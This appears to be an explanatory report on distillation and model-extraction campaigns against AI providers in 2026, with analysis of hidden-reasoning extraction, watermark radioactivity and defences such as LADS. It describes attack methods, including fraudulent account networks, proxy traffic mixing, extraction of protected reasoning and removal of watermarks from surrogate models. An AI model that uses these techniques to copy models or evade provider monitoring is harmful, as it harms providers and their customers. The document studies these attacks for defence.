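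In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this method on two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. For less than $20 in queries, they found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The method recovers only the last layer, which a thief could not have sold as a model. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

Anyone who steals a model's complete weights can do everything a customer can, without needing an account. They also avoid any protections the provider runs outside the model, such as filters that inspect answers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 distinct ways to steal weights and five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states. The public accusations of 2026, by contrast, are about querying models rather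 than stealing their weights.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Google complained that a campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, but did not name the firm responsible, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to the US Congress. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, which leaves roughly three million for Moonshot. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

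The US government took up the accusation in April. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, blamed mostly China-based actors for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July the government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to the OECD incident database entry *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

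The NSA announced on 8 September that it had issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA on what they called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

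China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. Chinese officials had said in talks in July that they were willing to act on proven theft, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, another summary of the Reuters investigation.

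Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news report carried by WDEZ, an American radio station, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distillation. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, who were allegedly trying to improve Alibaba's Qwen models.

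According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the same Anthropic report alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If Moonshot passed Claude's answers straight to those customers, it was reselling access to Claude and did not need a surrogate model.

OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. It describes an attempt in July to extract *protected reasoning*, the intermediate steps, hidden from customers, that a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI says the operators manipulated interactions with its models but did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. According to Tom's Hardware, the attempts began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and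 25 July. OpenAI calls them "not necessarily successful" and says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

The figures in the table are the accusers' own, except for the averages, which follow by division.

| Accuser and accused | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
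| Anthropic, September: Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 |
| Anthropic, September: Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |
| OpenAI, September: users partly linked to Moonshot, two days | over 4,000 | 16,000 | about 4 |

A provider could notice an account that sends 850 requests in a day, although some honest businesses with automated software send as many. Four requests in two days do not stand out. In that case OpenAI had to recognise what the requests had in common, and it found more than 15,000 users when it searched for similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*.

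Anthropic attributes the February campaigns to particular laboratories "with high confidence", based on matching IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and operated in sync. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. OpenAI was less certain about the July campaign. It believes that people associated with Moonshot formed the core of the campaign but does not know whether all the operators belonged together. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

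Most of that campaign's 16,000 requests came too late to shape Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, eight days before the peak. This timing weakens Business Today's suggestion that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to train K3, though the requests could have helped train a later model. In July, Moonshot denied that K3 was made by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, considered it "too early" to judge if the Chinese company had copied from his own company's models in this way.

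It is also unclear whether these campaigns only breach contracts or also steal intellectual property. The three American companies concluded that the campaigns had breached their terms of service, which Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes as a contractual violation. The OECD entry describes the July accusation against Moonshot as one of intellectual property theft.

### What hidden reasoning adds

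Providers hide their models' reasoning partly because it may contain steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI tested how much those steps help in training a surrogate. It started every training run from the same pre-trained model. The baseline runs used what customers normally see, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The comparison runs used the exact reasoning.

The surrogates first went through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples. After this stage, those with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The advantage persisted when the surrogate could use more computation on each answer.

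O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the surrogates with exact reasoning were better after both stages, without the qualification about budgets. That qualification suggests that the further training largely closed the gap at lower budgets. If so, hidden reasoning is partly a shortcut to something a developer with enough computing power can also reach by trial and error. The study provides little evidence on whether withholding the reasoning prevents copying, because its baseline was already a surrogate trained on the visible answers.

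OpenAI also measured how often automated attackers could recover protected reasoning. For reasoning generated for an earlier prompt, they succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning generated in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These were internal tests of OpenAI's own defence. The model and its safeguards changed together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

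A small success rate can still yield a useful training set. A campaign of 16,000 attempts would collect about 8,600 pieces of reasoning at a 54% success rate, more than the 5,000 answers in the Shanghai study, but only 32 at 0.2%. An attacker would now choose the easier target, where the rate is 0.9%. Collecting 5,000 pieces there would take about 560,000 attempts, less than half a percent of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. But such attempts look different from ordinary questions, so each one gives the provider a chance to notice the attack.

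Hiding the reasoning hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process goes wrong. A customer who sees only a summary may take longer to notice that a model has stopped following instructions.

### Watching customers and testing products

The evidence described for these accusations all comes from account records, not from a test like Verify, in which the source model's owner queries the finished model and counts matching answers. Account records can link a laboratory to a set of answers but cannot show that it trained on them. Testing the finished model can reveal traces of the source model's answers, though not who collected them or how.

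By watching accounts, the provider can act before a surrogate exists, but it has to keep watching them. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated requests. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a typical week.

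The threat model also underestimates the owner's access to some suspect models. Lukas and colleagues assume that the owner can send the suspect only a limited number of queries, but Kimi K3's parameters are public, so Anthropic or anyone else can run it without limit and inspect every layer. The threat model may overestimate the owner's power to deter copying, because it assumes that a thief who fails verification will face consequences. Moonshot has faced public accusations from two companies and a government, and Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American plan to counter distillation will frighten Chinese laboratories. If being identified does so little harm, a copier has hardly any reason to sacrifice accuracy to avoid identification. Its main obstacle is collecting the answers before the provider closes its accounts.

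### Fingerprints, and watermarks that pass to the surrogate

The best-known test of language-model fingerprints against a determined attacker is the 2025 study by Nasery and co-authors, who bypassed ten schemes. Their attacker hosts a model whose weights it already has, controls the replies to the owner's queries, and wants the model to stay useful to customers. This describes someone who breaks an open model's licence or sells a stolen model file, but not a laboratory that trains its own model on answers bought from someone else's, so the result mostly does not apply to the campaigns of 2026.

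For a laboratory of that kind, the natural evidence is a watermark in the source model's text. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step, and makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. A surrogate that trains on the text may pick up a little of this preference. The owner then has it write n tokens, counts the number g that fall in the favoured half, and computes

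z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Without the watermark, z is usually between −2 and 2. Suppose the surrogate picks favoured tokens 51% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, z is (5,100 − 5,000)/50 = 2, which is weak evidence. With 100,000 tokens, z is 6.3, which chance would produce less than once in a billion tests. Unlimited queries therefore help the owner greatly. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, so a phrase that the surrogate repeats a hundred times should be counted only once.

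Sander and co-authors showed in 2024 that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text retains detectable traces of the watermark. They called such text "radioactive", as Diao, Gai and colleagues recount in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). Even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, Sander and co-authors could detect the traces with a p-value below 0.00001. Unlike the triggers of a backdoor watermark, this signal is present in every answer the thief buys.

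But they did not try to remove the watermark from their surrogates. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan and co-authors assumed that the surrogate's developer would try. One of their methods rewords the answers before training, and another counteracts the inherited preference when the surrogate generates text. Both eliminated the watermark, and the second also preserved what the surrogate had learned. As with image classifiers, a watermark that survived ordinary copying could still be removed deliberately.

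Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the source model's reasoning instead of changing the choice of individual tokens. They do this to make the reasoning less useful as training material and to embed a signal that the owner can verify in a surrogate.

Even a clear watermark signal would not prove that the surrogate's maker took text directly from the owner's model, since the watermarked text could have come from public web pages or another company's surrogate. A provider could narrow down the source by using a separate key for accounts it suspects, much as DAWN registers false answers for each customer. Similarly, the September advisory recommends targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet.

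### Making extra accounts useless

Earlier defences that make a service's answers less useful for training a surrogate also make them somewhat less useful to everybody else. In May 2026, Diao and colleagues proposed LADS, a method that avoids this by changing only the random numbers a service uses to draw its tokens. They assume an attacker who controls K accounts and sends at most T queries from each to avoid attracting attention.

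The simplest version ignores prompts. Normally every request uses fresh random numbers. Under LADS, the numbers depend on the request's place in the account's history, so the seventh request from every account uses the same numbers and gets the same output. Within one account the numbers never repeat, and its owner sees the usual variety. An attacker who sends 200 requests from each of 50 accounts collects 10,000 outputs, but only 200 distinct ones.

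Learning theory gives an idea of the damage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's average loss on n independent training examples and its expected loss on new ones is at most

2R(n) + B × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here B is the largest possible loss, and R(n) measures how easily this type of model can fit pure noise in n examples. The defence reduces n from K × T = 10,000 to T = 200. For B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term rises from 0.012 to 0.087, a factor of √50, or about seven, and R(n) typically grows by the same factor. The formula limits how large the gap can be but does not predict its size for a particular surrogate, though Diao and colleagues argue that bounds of this form are tight up to constants.

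Real customers send different prompts, so the full version groups prompts with similar meanings. The random numbers depend on the group and on how many prompts from that group the account has already sent. Diao and colleagues tested this version on mathematics and programming, with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the source and three surrogates of seven or eight billion parameters. These surrogates did worse than surrogates trained on ordinary answers.

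A customer with one account loses nothing, by construction, because each answer has the same probabilities as before and is independent of the account's other answers. This guarantee doesn't cover people who pool their answers. If 50 employees of a company each ask for a slogan from their own accounts, they may get far fewer than 50 different ideas.

An attacker can also adapt to defences. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested leading defences on mathematics problems against surrogates that gave more weight to the most valuable examples. These surrogates recovered substantially more of the source model's skill than tests with passive surrogates had suggested. Against LADS, an attacker could discard the duplicates and spread its prompts over as many groups as possible.

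The attacker could also use each account more heavily. If the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba all came from the same 3,500 accounts, each account sent an average of about 43,000. An account with that many exchanges would have collected more than eight times as many answers as the Shanghai researchers used, and LADS would not have changed the quality of any of them. Diao and colleagues rely on the provider to notice an account that busy.
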